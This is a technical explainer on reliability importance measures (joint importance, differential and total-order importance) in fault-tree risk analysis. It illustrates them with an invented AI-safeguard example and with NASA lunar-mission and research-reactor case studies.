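J is twice as large for the filter and monitoring as for refusals and monitoring, but the interaction is the same size for both pairs, 0.0009, because halving the refusal failure rate lowers it by ten percentage points, while halving the filter's miss rate lowers it by only five. Ignoring the sign, J is 29 times as large for refusals and the filter as for monitoring and response, but the interaction is only about five times as large.

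Chen and Bi (2010), in *Joint Failure-Importance of Components in Fault Tree*, made a similar criticism. They argued that the measure mainly reflects the positions of two components and the relationship between them, so it cannot rank weak components correctly. In the invented case, J for refusals and the filter depends only on monitoring and response, so it would be 0.58 whether the model failed to refuse 1% of requests or 90%.

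The criticism is fair if someone ranks by J alone, and Chen and Bi proposed a modified score. It is simpler to use J together with the Birnbaum values. In *Comparing with the joint importance…*, Dui, Tian and colleagues (2022) score a pair by multiplying each Birnbaum value by its change, adding the results, and then adding J times the product of the two changes. They divide this sum by the change in risk for the whole system, also calculated with pair interactions. The numerator matches the last column of the table, apart from the sign.

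J can matter even when the changes are small. If the refusal failure rate falls by two percentage points while the filter's miss rate rises by one, the first-order effects cancel and the DIM is undefined. Only the interaction term remains, and it lowers the risk by 1%, since 0.58 × (−0.02) × 0.01 = −0.000116.

The sign also helps decide what to repair first. *Determination of Corrective Maintenance Priorities Using Joint Reliability Importance* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2007) uses it to adjust repair priorities that were based on single-event measures. Suppose monitoring and response have both failed completely. The risk is 0.02 and stays there until the company has repaired both. If refusals and the filter have both failed, the risk is 0.58, and restoring the filter to its normal miss rate cuts this to 0.058 before anyone repairs refusals.

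### Systems that need k of n parts

The rule for finding the sign from the tree does not work for voting systems. Suppose the developer replaces the output filter with five independent detectors, each of which misses 30% of harmful outputs. This is a k-out-of-n system, which blocks an output only if at least k of its n detectors flag it. With a higher k, it blocks fewer harmless answers.

Hong, Koo and Lie derived a formula for J in such systems in *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* (2002). The four cases give a simple version. The five-detector filter fails when at least m = 6 − k detectors miss. Pick two detectors and let N be the number of misses among the other three. If both of the chosen detectors miss, the filter fails when N is at least m − 2. If one misses, N must be at least m − 1, and if neither misses, at least m. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

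J = P(N = m − 2) − P(N = m − 1)

Suppose the filter fails when at least m detectors miss, and let N be the number of misses among the detectors other than the chosen two. When N = m − 2, the filter fails only if both chosen detectors miss, so they act as a parallel pair. When N = m − 1, a miss by either one is enough, so they act as a series pair. J is the probability that N = m − 2 minus the probability that N = m − 1.

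| Flags needed to block | Filter's miss rate | J for any two detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.472 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.832 | −0.34 |

These values are for the filter's own miss rate. Multiplying them by the filter's Birnbaum importance, 0.116, gives the values for the whole system without changing their signs.

Raising the threshold from three flags to four makes overlapping detectors depend on each other. A higher miss rate can have the same effect. For identical detectors, J is zero when the miss rate equals (n − k)/(n − 1), which is 0.25 when four of five detectors must flag an output. With that threshold, detectors that each miss 20% of harmful outputs overlap, with a J of 0.13, while detectors that each miss 30% depend on each other.

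Hong and colleagues also found where the sign of J changes when the parts are not identical. With three detectors and two required flags, J for any two of them is 1 − 2q, where q is the miss rate of the third, so the sign changes at q = 0.5. If the third detector is reliable, one more flag is usually enough, so the other two overlap. If it misses most harmful outputs, both of the others usually have to flag the output, so they need each other.

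At q = 0.5, when each of the three detectors misses half of harmful outputs, J is zero, so improving one detector does not change the value of improving another. Each detector is still important, with a Birnbaum importance of 0.5, the highest possible value for three identical detectors.

### Three or more events

*Analysis for joint importance of components in a coherent system* (Gao, Cui and Li, 2007) extended the definition to any number of events. For k events, J is the derivative of the risk with respect to all k probabilities. The case formula then has 2ᵏ cases, each with a plus sign if an even number of safeguards in the group work and a minus sign if an odd number do.

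For refusals, the filter and monitoring, only two of the eight cases have any risk. If all three fail, harm is certain. If only refusals and the filter fail, harm occurs if the response team also fails, which has a probability of 0.4. J is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

A third-order J measures how the interaction between two events changes with the third. Refusals and the filter have a J of 1 when monitoring has failed and 0.4 when it works, and the difference is again 0.6. Better monitoring therefore reduces the overlap between refusals and the filter. Refusals, monitoring and response have a third-order J of −0.1. Refusals and monitoring do not interact if the response team always fails, but have a J of 0.1 if it never does, because monitoring can overlap with refusals only if someone acts on the flags.

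At third order, the sign of J no longer separates overlapping safeguards from mutually dependent ones. If harm requires all three safeguards to fail, the risk is p₁p₂p₃ and the third-order J is +1. If any one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and the third-order J is also +1. Dewan and Jain's formulas likewise give positive values for three parts in one series group and for three parts in one parallel group. An analyst has to look at the pairs to tell the two systems apart.

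Four safeguards have 11 values of J, one for each of the six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. Analysts need the higher-order values mainly to calculate the exact effect of large changes.

### The joint importance of a cut set

Borgonovo proves that the J of a minimal cut set equals 1 under the rare-event approximation. In the invented case, the risk formula becomes Q ≈ abc + abd under this approximation. Differentiating abc with respect to a, b and c gives 1, and abd disappears because it does not contain c.

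The exact values are 0.6 for {A, B, C} and 0.7 for {A, B, D}. Borgonovo describes the J of a cut set as the probability that the set is critical to the system. {A, B, C} is critical only if the response team would have acted on a flag, which happens 60% of the time. If the team would not have acted, harm occurs whether or not monitoring works. {A, B, D} is critical only when monitoring works, which happens 70% of the time. If monitoring and response failed 3% and 4% of the time instead, the values would be 0.96 and 0.97.

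The approximation also distorts the values for pairs:

| Pair | Exact J | J under the rare-event approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filter | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Refusals and response | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Filter and monitoring | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Filter and response | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Monitoring and response | −0.02 | 0 |

The last row shows the most serious error. Borgonovo shows that, under the approximation, a group of events has zero joint importance if and only if no cut set contains the whole group. Monitoring and response are never in the same cut set, so the approximation gives them zero joint importance even though they interact.

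In any model where failures can only raise the risk, the approximate risk is a sum of products of failure probabilities, all with plus signs. None of its derivatives can be negative, so software that uses the approximation will never show that two safeguards need each other. A developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that monitoring and the response team can be improved separately with no loss.

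Every cut set has the same J under the approximation, so J cannot rank cut sets either. They can be ranked by their probabilities, which are 0.006 for {A, B, C} and 0.008 for {A, B, D}.

Joint importance can also describe how closely two cut sets are related. Hong, Koo and Lie (2000), in *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events*, calculated it for gate events, which are the outputs of AND and OR conditions inside a fault tree. The calculation is difficult because the same basic event can feed both gates, which makes the gates dependent even if the basic events are independent. In the invented example, both cut sets contain refusals and the filter. The two cut sets occur together with probability 0.0024, which is 50 times the product of their separate probabilities.

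### When repairing a part raises the risk

In the examples so far, a failure never reduces the risk. Engineers call such systems coherent. In a non-coherent system, repairing a part can cause the system to fail. Lu and Jiang (2007), in *Joint Failure Importance for Noncoherent Fault Trees*, extended J to these systems and applied it to a shutdown system in a Canadian-designed nuclear reactor. They found that the sign is still useful but that its properties are more complex.

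Borgonovo analyses a non-coherent system with three events, and an invented pair of filters has the same structure. The main filter would miss 10% of harmful outputs and is offline 20% of the time. When it is offline, a backup takes over, which would miss only 5%. Write m and k for the two miss rates and u for the chance that the main filter is offline:

Q = ku + m(1 − u) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.09

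If engineers keep the main filter online all the time, the risk rises to 0.10. The Birnbaum importance of the main filter being offline is k − m = −0.05, which is negative because the outage lowers the risk.

J for the backup's miss rate and the outage is +1, which in a coherent system would mean that the outage becomes less important as the backup improves. Here, halving the backup's miss rate changes the outage's Birnbaum importance from −0.05 to −0.075, so the outage's effect gets larger. An analyst therefore has to check the signs of the Birnbaum values before interpreting J.

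The rare-event approximation can also make an interaction appear where there is none. Any of three combinations is enough to cause harm: the backup misses while the main filter is offline, the main filter misses while it is online, or both filters would miss. Borgonovo calls these prime implicants because, unlike cut sets, they can include working parts. Under the approximation, all three combinations have a J of 1. But the exact J for the two miss rates is zero, however small they are, because each output passes through only one filter.

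## What happens to the scores when the changes are large?

Halving all four failure probabilities in the invented case reduces the risk by 0.0100, but the Birnbaum values predict 0.0162. Joint importance accounts for the difference exactly, as it would for changes of any size.

### Why the expansion ends

The risk is multilinear, so its formula never contains a square. In the invented case, both cut sets occur together only when A, B, C and D all happen, which has probability abcd. It is not a²b²cd, because the model can fail to refuse only once per attempt.

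Borgonovo used this property to find where a Taylor expansion of the risk stops. A Taylor expansion calculates a change in a function from its derivatives at the starting point, and for most functions the list of terms is endless. Here, any derivative taken twice with respect to the same probability is zero. Only the Birnbaum importances and the joint importances remain, one for each group of events:

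ΔQ = Σ BᵢΔpᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔpᵢΔpⱼ + Σ JᵢⱼₖΔpᵢΔpⱼΔpₖ + …

The sums run over single events, pairs, groups of three and so on, up to the group of all n events. The expansion has no remainder, even if a probability jumps to 0 or 1.

Four safeguards give 15 terms. The table shows their sums, grouped by the number of safeguards involved, for a 50% cut and a 50% rise in all four failure probabilities.

| Terms involving | Number of terms | All four cut by 50% | All four raised by 50% |
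|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 4 | −0.01620 | +0.01620 |
| Two safeguards | 6 | +0.00690 | +0.00690 |
| Three safeguards | 4 | −0.00055 | +0.00055 |
| All four | 1 | −0.00015 | −0.00015 |
| Change in risk | 15 | −0.0100 | +0.0235 |

The two columns contain the same numbers, but some have opposite signs. Borgonovo and Smith prove that this always happens when an analyst reverses a set of changes. Terms with an odd number of events change sign, because each is a product of an odd number of changes, and terms with an even number do not. Equal and opposite changes can therefore affect risk by different amounts. In the invented case, a 50% deterioration adds more than twice as much risk as a 50% improvement removes.

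Their example is a small belief network with four inputs. A belief network calculates the probability of one statement from the probabilities of others. Raising all four inputs by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.0335, and the four separate effects add up to 125% of that change. Lowering all four by 0.1 raises the output by 0.0465, and the separate effects add up to about 90% of that change. An analyst who tested only one direction would misjudge how much interactions matter in the other.

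### Terms that an analyst can rule out

Two events cannot interact if no product in the risk formula contains both of them. Their joint importance is then zero, as is that of every larger group that includes them.

Nuclear models multiply the yearly frequency of each initiating event, such as a loss of power, by the chance that the plant's protections then fail, and add the results. The frequencies of different initiating events are never multiplied together, so they cannot interact. An AI developer might likewise count attempts by fraudsters and attempts by hackers separately. If both numbers rise, the two increases in yearly harm add up, although each number still interacts with the failure probabilities of the safeguards.

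The rare-event approximation shortens the expansion further. It leaves out the overlap between cut sets, so no term can involve more events than the largest cut set contains. In the invented case, the expansion would end at groups of three.

Borgonovo's proof does not require failures to be independent. If they are dependent, the risk is still multilinear, but in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the filter misses an output given that the model has failed to refuse. A component can then have several probabilities, one for each set of circumstances in which it may fail. Each of its scores describes failure in one set of circumstances rather than overall.

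The property depends on treating the probabilities as the inputs. If a part breaks at rate λ and engineers repair it at rate μ, in the long run it is out of order for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time. This fraction is not linear in either rate, and its Taylor expansion has infinitely many terms.

### Adding interactions to the DIM

Zio and Podofillini (2006), in *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure*, took the first step beyond the ordinary DIM by including pairs. Their second-order DIM credits an event with its own term and with every pair term that contains it:

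DIMᴵᴵᵢ = (BᵢΔpᵢ + Σ JᵢⱼΔpᵢΔpⱼ) / (all single terms + all pair terms)

The numerator's sum runs over the other events j. Each pair term appears in the numerators of both events in the pair but only once in the denominator, so the scores of the events in a group no longer add up to the group's score. Zio and Podofillini accepted this loss of additivity. In a numerical application, they found that including pairs can change the ranking of components.

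When the developer halves all four failure probabilities, the single term for refusals is −0.0058 and its three pair terms are 0.0029, 0.0009 and 0.0014. These add up to a numerator of −0.0006. The denominator is −0.0162 + 0.0069 = −0.0093, so the score for refusals is 0.065.

The filter, monitoring and the response team also score 0.065. The four safeguards would tie in this fault tree whatever their starting probabilities, because at a cut of exactly one half, each safeguard's single term and pair terms add up to abcd/4.

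The second-order total is only 7% short of the actual reduction, but the approximation is poor when divided among the safeguards. For refusals, the omitted terms add up to −0.0010, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.0006 from the terms it includes. Almost all of the difference between safeguards is now in the terms for three and four events, which the approximation omits.

Slightly larger cuts produce scores with the wrong sign. If all four failure probabilities fall by 60%, the second-order DIM is −0.056 for both refusals and the filter, as if strengthening them had raised the risk. In a system where harm occurs only if all three safeguards fail, halving each failure probability gives every safeguard a second-order DIM of zero, although together the improvements remove seven-eighths of the risk.

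Pair terms improve the DIM when the changes are moderate. For a 10% cut in all four probabilities, the second-order scores are 0.321 each for refusals and the filter, 0.105 for monitoring and 0.159 for response. Including every interaction would change each score by at most 0.002.

*Reliability importance analysis of Markovian systems at steady state using perturbation analysis* (Do Van, Barros and Bérenguer, 2008) extends the measure to any order k for systems with shared loads and spare parts, modelled by the rates at which they move between states. The order-k DIM is the sum of all terms that contain the event and involve at most k events, divided by the sum of all terms of at most k events. The third-order scores for the halving are 0.147 for refusals and the filter, 0.071 for response and 0.046 for monitoring. These scores break the tie, but the analyst still has to justify stopping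 at the third order.

### Total-order importance

Borgonovo's total-order importance (DT) for an event is the sum of all the terms that contain that event, divided by the actual change in risk. The sum is exact because the expansion has a finite number of terms.

It also has a shortcut that avoids calculating any joint importance. Suppose the analyst changes every probability except one. Each term that contains the unchanged event includes a zero, so it disappears, and all the other terms remain. The change that has gone missing is the sum the analyst needs:

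DTᵢ = [Q(all changed) − Q(all changed except i)] / [Q(all changed) − Q(none changed)]

To find DT for refusals, the developer halves the other three probabilities and leaves a at 0.2. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.0032. The full plan lowers the risk to 0.0016, so leaving out the refusal work loses 0.0016 of the 0.0100 reduction, and DT is 0.16.

Borgonovo and Smith add two companion scores. The individual share is the change from altering one event alone, divided by the actual change from altering all of them. The interaction share is DT minus the individual share.

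| Safeguard | Individual share | Second-order DIM | Third-order DIM | DT | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.58 | 0.065 | 0.147 | 0.16 | −0.42 |
| Filter | 0.58 | 0.065 | 0.147 | 0.16 | −0.42 |
| Monitoring | 0.18 | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Response team | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.085 | −0.195 |
| Sum | 1.62 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.465 | −1.155 |

The individual shares add up to 1.62 because each safeguard gets credit for catching attempts that another one would also have caught. The DTs add up to 0.465 because no safeguard gets credit for those attempts when the others have already improved. Shapley values, which average a safeguard's contribution over every possible order of the improvements, always add up to 1.

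A safeguard with a negative interaction share contributes less as part of the plan than it would alone. Monitoring's share is negative even though monitoring depends on the response team, because its overlap with refusals and the filter has a larger effect than that dependence.

When safeguards get worse, the pattern reverses. If all four failure probabilities rise by 50%, the individual shares are 0.25 each for refusals and the filter, 0.08 for monitoring and 0.12 for response, which sum to 0.69. The DTs, in the same order, are 0.50, 0.50, 0.11 and 0.21, which sum to 1.32. Preventing only the deterioration in refusals would avoid half of the increase in risk.

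### The cost of the calculation

Computing all three scores for n events takes 2n + 2 runs of the risk model: one with nothing changed, one with everything changed, n with a single event changed, and n with everything changed except one event. Borgonovo and Smith point out that standard risk software already does about as much computation to produce risk achievement worth and its counterpart for perfect parts.

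With four safeguards this means 10 runs, only six fewer than the 16 needed to try every combination. With 100 events it means 202 runs, while the full expansion could contain more than 10³⁰ terms. Borgonovo and Smith relied on the smaller number of runs when they applied the measures to a model of a lunar mission with hundreds of basic events.

A formula later in the paper is labeled DT but gives the individual share, apparently because of a misprint. Anyone who programs it will get 0.58 for refusals instead of 0.16.

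The shortcut works for any function, not only multilinear ones, so it can score changes in repair rates or staff workload, where the expansion may have infinitely many terms. Like the DIM, DT can compare inputs with different units. In an example from the same paper, a dangerous event occurs 0.1 times a year and the only barrier against it fails with probability 0.1. If the frequency rises by 0.07 and the failure probability by 0.08, DT is 0.61 for the frequency and 0.66 for the failure probability.

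### Two different decisions

DT measures how much of a planned improvement the developer would lose by leaving out one part. The individual share measures how much it would gain by doing only that part. For the halving, both scores rank refusals and the filter first, then the response team, then monitoring, but in other cases they can disagree completely.

Suppose a different plan halves the refusal failure rate, cuts the monitoring and response failure rates by 90%, and leaves the filter unchanged. The risk falls from 0.0116 to 0.0007.

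| Part of the plan | Individual share | DT |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals: failure rate halved | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring: failure rate cut to a tenth | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Response: failure rate cut to a tenth | 0.46 | 0.32 |

If the developer can afford only one of the three, it should choose refusals, which would deliver 53% of the full reduction. If it can afford two, it should choose monitoring and response, which would together deliver 94%. Refusals therefore correctly rank first when the budget covers one safeguard and last when it covers two.

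The gap between the two scores grows with the size of the changes. The table shows this for refusals when the developer cuts all four failure probabilities by the same percentage.

| Cut in all four probabilities | Individual share of refusals | DT of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

At 1%, both scores are close to 0.358, the DIM under equal percentage changes. Borgonovo proves that DT always approaches the DIM as the changes shrink. The DIM stays at 0.358 in every row.

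### Groups of safeguards

*Total Order Reliability in PSA*, a conference paper by Borgonovo and Smith (2010), extends DT to groups of events. To score a group, the analyst changes everything except that group, subtracts the resulting change in risk from the total change in risk, and divides the difference by the total. Scoring a group takes no more work than scoring a single event.

The table shows four of the six pairs in the invented case, for the plan that halves all four probabilities. The other two pairs have the filter in place of refusals and the same scores as the matching pairs with refusals.

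| Pair | Share if only this pair improves | DT of the pair | Sum of the two DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filter | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Refusals and monitoring | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Refusals and response | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.245 |
| Monitoring and response | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.145 |

For the overlapping pairs, the DT of the pair exceeds the sum, because each safeguard partly covers for the loss of the other and cancelling both removes that cover. For monitoring and response, the DT of the pair is smaller than the sum, because once the developer cancels the work on one, the work on the other is worth less.

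The second and third columns are linked because the share of the reduction lost by leaving out a pair and the share achieved by improving only the other two safeguards add up to 1. For example, refusals and the filter have a DT of 0.48 because improving only monitoring and response achieves 0.52 of the reduction.

### Three ageing components

Borgonovo tested the measure on an example from *Evaluations of core melt frequency effects due to component aging and maintenance* (Vesely, Kurth and Scalzo, 1990), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on how ageing equipment affects the risk of a reactor accident. Ageing is a good test case for these scores because it raises many failure probabilities together.

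In the example, the system fails only if three components all fail, with probabilities 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. The risk is their product, 0.00006. The Birnbaum values are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.0002 respectively. The joint importance is 0.3 for components 1 and 2, 0.01 for 1 and 3, 0.02 for 2 and 3, and 1 for all three.

Borgonovo raised all three probabilities by the same amount and varied that amount from 0.0001 to 0.5. The table gives the DTs at four sizes, alongside the ordinary DIM. The row for 0.05 is calculated from the same formula.

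| Increase in each probability | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, any size | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| DT, 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| DT, 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| DT, 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| DT, 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

Pair effects are already visible at an increase of 0.001, where component 1 has an individual share of 0.315 and a second-order score of 0.347. Adding the three-way term changes that score only in the fourth decimal place. The three-way term makes up 9% of the total change at an increase of 0.05 and 19% at 0.1. Borgonovo considers it relevant above about 0.1, but an analyst who wants shares accurate to a few percentage points would have to include it at smaller increases.

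An increase of 0.001 is a tenth of component 2's failure probability, and an increase of 0.1 is ten times that probability. When all the components have to fail, the size of a pair term relative to a single term depends on how large the change is compared with the probability it alters. For safeguards that seldom fail, interactions therefore start to matter after a smaller absolute increase in failure probability.

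Component 2 ranks first at every size of change, but component 1's score comes close to it as the changes get larger. The three-way term is the same for all three components, and at an increase of 0.5 it accounts for 59% of the change in risk. Each component's individual effect accounts for about 1% or less.

The rise in component 3's score from 0.02 to 0.63 matters more for a decision. At the start, component 3 hardly seems worth maintaining because components 1 and 2 almost never fail together. After an increase of 0.2, components 1 and 2 have failure probabilities of 0.22 and 0.21, and keeping component 3 from deteriorating would have avoided 40% of the added risk.

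The first-order column in Borgonovo's table differs slightly from the DIM row here because he divides the single terms by the exact change in risk, whereas the DIM divides them by the first-order total. His figures of 0.315, 0.630 and 0.021 are therefore individual shares and add up to 0.965.

### A share of the change and a share of the present risk

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is a share of the present risk, while DT is a share of a change in risk. Borgonovo and Smith compare the two in their conference paper.

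Their example is a system of three components that fails when at least two of them fail. The components' failure probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the system's risk of failure is 0.098. They consider two sets of changes. The first raises every component's failure probability by 10%. The second does the same for components 2 and 3 but doubles the failure probability of component 1.

| Component | Score that the paper calls FV | DT, all up by 10% | DT, component 1 doubled |
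|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

When every probability rises by 10%, DT gives the same order as the score for present risk. When component 1 deteriorates faster, it moves from last place to first and accounts for 73% of the increase in risk. The score for present risk doesn't reflect this because it contains no information about what will change.

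The second column gives criticality importances, not Fussell-Vesely importances in the cut-set sense. The shares of risk from cut sets containing each component are higher, at 0.45, 0.76 and 0.86.

Borgonovo and Smith also show that DT equals their FV score when the system moves from perfect reliability to its present state. The labelling matters here because the result holds for the criticality values but would fail for cut-set shares wherever cut sets can occur together.

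In the invented case, such a move would raise the four failure probabilities from zero to 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The DTs would be 1 for refusals and the filter, 0.31 for monitoring and 0.48 for response, the same as their criticality scores. Refusals would score 1 because keeping them perfect would have prevented all of the risk.

If the developer reversed the move and made all four safeguards perfect, every DT would be zero, because the plan would still eliminate the risk with any one of its four parts left out. The scores of 1, 1, 0.31 and 0.48 would become the individual shares. For any pair of states, the DT of a change in one direction equals the individual share of the opposite change, since both compare the same two risks.

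## How much did interactions matter in a full-scale risk model?

Borgonovo and Smith tested their scores on a model of a lunar mission that two teams of analysts had built for NASA. For 342 of the 393 events they scored, interactions made up at least a tenth of the event's total-order importance (DT), the share of the change in risk that involves the event. The event with the highest DT had almost no effect on risk when changed alone.

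### The mission and its model

The model divides the mission into eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth. It covers loss of the crew and loss of the mission, where the astronauts fail to carry out their work on the Moon. Seven main systems, including propulsion, electric power and life support, each have a fault tree for every phase. The trees include dependencies between systems, such as thermal control needing electric power, and common-cause failures that disable several redundant components together.

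The model in *Determining Interactions in PSA models* (Smith and Borgonovo, 2010) had 150 fault trees and about 800 basic events. The software dropped every cut set with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, leaving around 4,446 cut sets and 393 events. The mission it modeled was hypothetical, so the results describe a design on paper.

Borgonovo and Smith scored the inputs by moving them all together across ranges that reflected the analysts' uncertainty about each input's value. The scores therefore show which inputs account for the difference between an optimistic and a pessimistic version of the same model. They do not show the effect of a policy change, such as NASA cutting back on inspections, which would raise some probabilities a little and leave most of them unchanged.

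### Results for single events

The calculation took 788 runs of the model (2 × 393 + 2) and a few seconds on a personal computer.

| Event | Individual share of the change in risk | DT |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | 34.5% |
| 143 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

An analyst who changed one event at a time would choose to control event 374. Keeping it at its starting value would avoid about 17% of the increase in risk, but keeping event 152 at its starting value would avoid twice as much. Interactions accounted for most of the importance of seven of the top ten events.

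Event 374 has the same score in both columns, so it has no net interaction with anything else and can probably cause the loss by itself. The DT of event 152 is about 100 times its individual share. Two failures that must both occur to cause a loss would produce the same pattern if each probability rose a hundredfold. The risk from the pair would rise 10,000-fold, but raising only one probability would produce about 1% of that increase.

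The DTs of events 152 and 143 add up to 67.5%, but controlling both may avoid much less than that. If the two events matter mainly because they occur together, both DTs include the same interaction.

Borgonovo and Smith withheld the names of the events and the size of the change in risk for confidentiality, so readers can't check whether the interactions make engineering sense, or whether 35% of the change is a large risk or a negligible one. As a hypothetical example, they suggest that if event 152 were an operator error, training could prevent the increase.

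### Results for whole systems

Borgonovo and Smith also grouped the 393 events into 15 systems, few enough to try every combination of changed and unchanged systems. This took 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs and about an hour.

The largest single term was the interaction between systems 2 and 3. System 2 had a DT of about 41%, system 3 about 35%, and system 12, the third highest, about 17%. System 3 contributed little by itself. Keeping either system 2 or 3 from deteriorating removes their interaction, so a planner who can work on only one could reasonably choose the cheaper one.

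Interactions contributed more than individual effects for seven systems and less for five others. Borgonovo and Smith found no significant interaction among three or more systems. An analyst who expected this could have stopped after 122 runs: one with no changes, one with all of them, 15 with one system changed and 105 with two. If the single and pair terms add up to nearly the whole change, the terms for three or more systems are small or cancel out.

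The result depends on how the analyst groups the events. Suppose the developer in the invented case halves all four failure probabilities and treats refusals and the filter as one system and monitoring and response as another. The 15 terms then reduce to 0.87 for the first system, 0.52 for the second and −0.39 for their interaction. The overlap between refusals and the filter now counts toward the first system's individual share, and the −0.39 includes every interaction among three or four safeguards. A table of systems can therefore show only pair interactions even when the events inside the systems interact in groups of three or more.

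### A reactor model with named events

Borgonovo (2010), in *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models*, had already applied the same scores to a smaller model whose events have names. The model covers a large loss of cooling water at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. It has 44 basic events and 239 cut sets, and it includes the yearly frequency of the accident.

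Borgonovo moved all 45 inputs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their uncertainty ranges. He described each range with a lognormal distribution and an error factor of 10, which means that the 95th percentile is 10 times the median and the median is 10 times the 5th percentile. Every input therefore rose a hundredfold. The frequency of core damage rose about 40,000-fold, from 2.0 × 10⁻¹² to 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per year. (The 2009 manuscript of *A Methodology for Determining Interactions* prints these two figures in the opposite order, but all its scores are positive, so the risk must have gone up.)

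The 45 individual effects add up to only 0.5% of the increase. Interactions account for the rest, and they also change the ranking.

| Input | Rank by individual share | Rank by DT | DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the accident | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| Level control faults | 2 | 9 | 7% |
| Common-cause failure of valve paths to open | 3 | 12 | 6% |
| Pump 4 out for testing or maintenance | 13 | 2 | 38% |
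| Pump 3 heating and ventilation fails | 26 | 3 | 31% |
| Pump 1 out for testing or maintenance | 27 | 4 | 29% |

Without the accident frequency, the top-weighted correlation between the two rankings is −0.03, so the two orders are practically unrelated.

The sizes of the scores suggest why. The DT of level control faults is 100 times their individual share, which fits a case where a fault and the accident together are enough to cause core damage. For pump 1 the ratio is a million, or 100 × 100 × 100, which fits a cut set that contains the accident and the failures of all three pumps. A pump matters little while two others can replace it, but much more when those two become a hundred times more likely to fail.

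If the errors in the estimates were independent, all 45 inputs would be very unlikely to be at the bad end of their ranges together. Inputs that come from the same estimate are more likely to be wrong together. Borgonovo also scored the model by its 31 parameters, some of which affect several events. One parameter, which sets the probability of a heating and ventilation failure for all three pumps, ranks fifth by individual share and second by DT, and accounts for half of the increase in risk. Both studies probably show interactions close to their strongest, because they move every input from one end of its range to the other.

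### Finding the size of change at which interactions matter

An analyst can ignore interactions and use the DIM if the changes are small enough. Borgonovo and Smith propose a way to find out how small they must be. The analyst makes tiny changes to all inputs and calculates the fraction of each event's DT that comes from interactions, then repeats this with increasingly large changes until the fraction exceeds a chosen limit for at least one event.

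For the lunar model, the limit was 10%, and the error factor rose from 1.001 to 12 in 14 steps. The model crossed the limit at an error factor of 1.01, where each input's 95th percentile is 2% above its 5th. Interactions dominated once the error factor exceeded 1.7, where the 95th percentile is about three times the 5th.

Borgonovo and Smith convert the first result into an average change of 0.004 in a basic event's probability, and suggest that planners can disregard interactions when the changes are smaller. This figure is probably much too high. They print the change as 2 × EF × median, where EF is the error factor. An EF of 1 means there is no uncertainty, so the change should be zero, but this formula gives twice the median. Their own definition of EF gives (EF − 1/EF) × median. At an EF of 1.01, that is about 0.02 times the median, while the printed formula gives 2.02 times. If they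 calculated the average with the printed formula, the correct figure is about 0.00004.

An average absolute change would be a poor guide even if it were correct, because the event probabilities in the reactor model range from about 0.0000005 to 0.08. A change of 0.004 is a twentieth of the largest probability and more than 8,000 times the smallest. The percentage is safer to use, and it puts the limit for the lunar model at a rise of about 2% in every input.

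The invented case has a higher limit. If the developer lowers all four failure probabilities by the same percentage, interactions reach 10% of the DT of refusals and the filter when the cut is just over 5%, which is about one percentage point for refusals and half a point for the filter. If the safeguards get worse, interactions reach 10% when the probabilities rise by about 6%.

The limit is lower in larger models partly because an event can have more partners. If every probability in a cut set rises by 2%, an event needs about six partners before interactions make up 10% of its DT. The procedure stops at the first event to reach 10%, so a few events in very large cut sets may determine the result for the whole model. An analyst could avoid this by testing only the events with high DTs.

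The test can also miss interactions that cancel out. Borgonovo writes that the method is sure to detect interactions if the risk moves in only one direction as each input rises, and that models of coherent systems meet this condition. The invented case is coherent, but it is a counterexample. Suppose the developer halves the monitoring failure rate, lowers the refusal failure rate from 0.2 to 0.15 and lowers the response failure rate from 0.4 to 0.2. The Birnbaum importance of monitoring is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012 before the other two changes and 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.012 after them, so its interaction share is zero, although monitoring overlaps with refusals and depends on the response team. Refusals and response still have nonzero interaction shares, so an analyst should check every event before concluding that there are no interactions.

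### Other uses in engineering

Several nuclear applications have used first-order scores, which leave interactions out. *Importance measures in ranking piping components for risk informed in-service inspection* (Vinod, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2003) applied the DIM to pipes that nuclear plants inspect periodically during their working life. Plants want to inspect the pipes that matter most for risk and skip unnecessary inspections. The DIM suits this task because it can score piping components of any size, from a single part to a long section.

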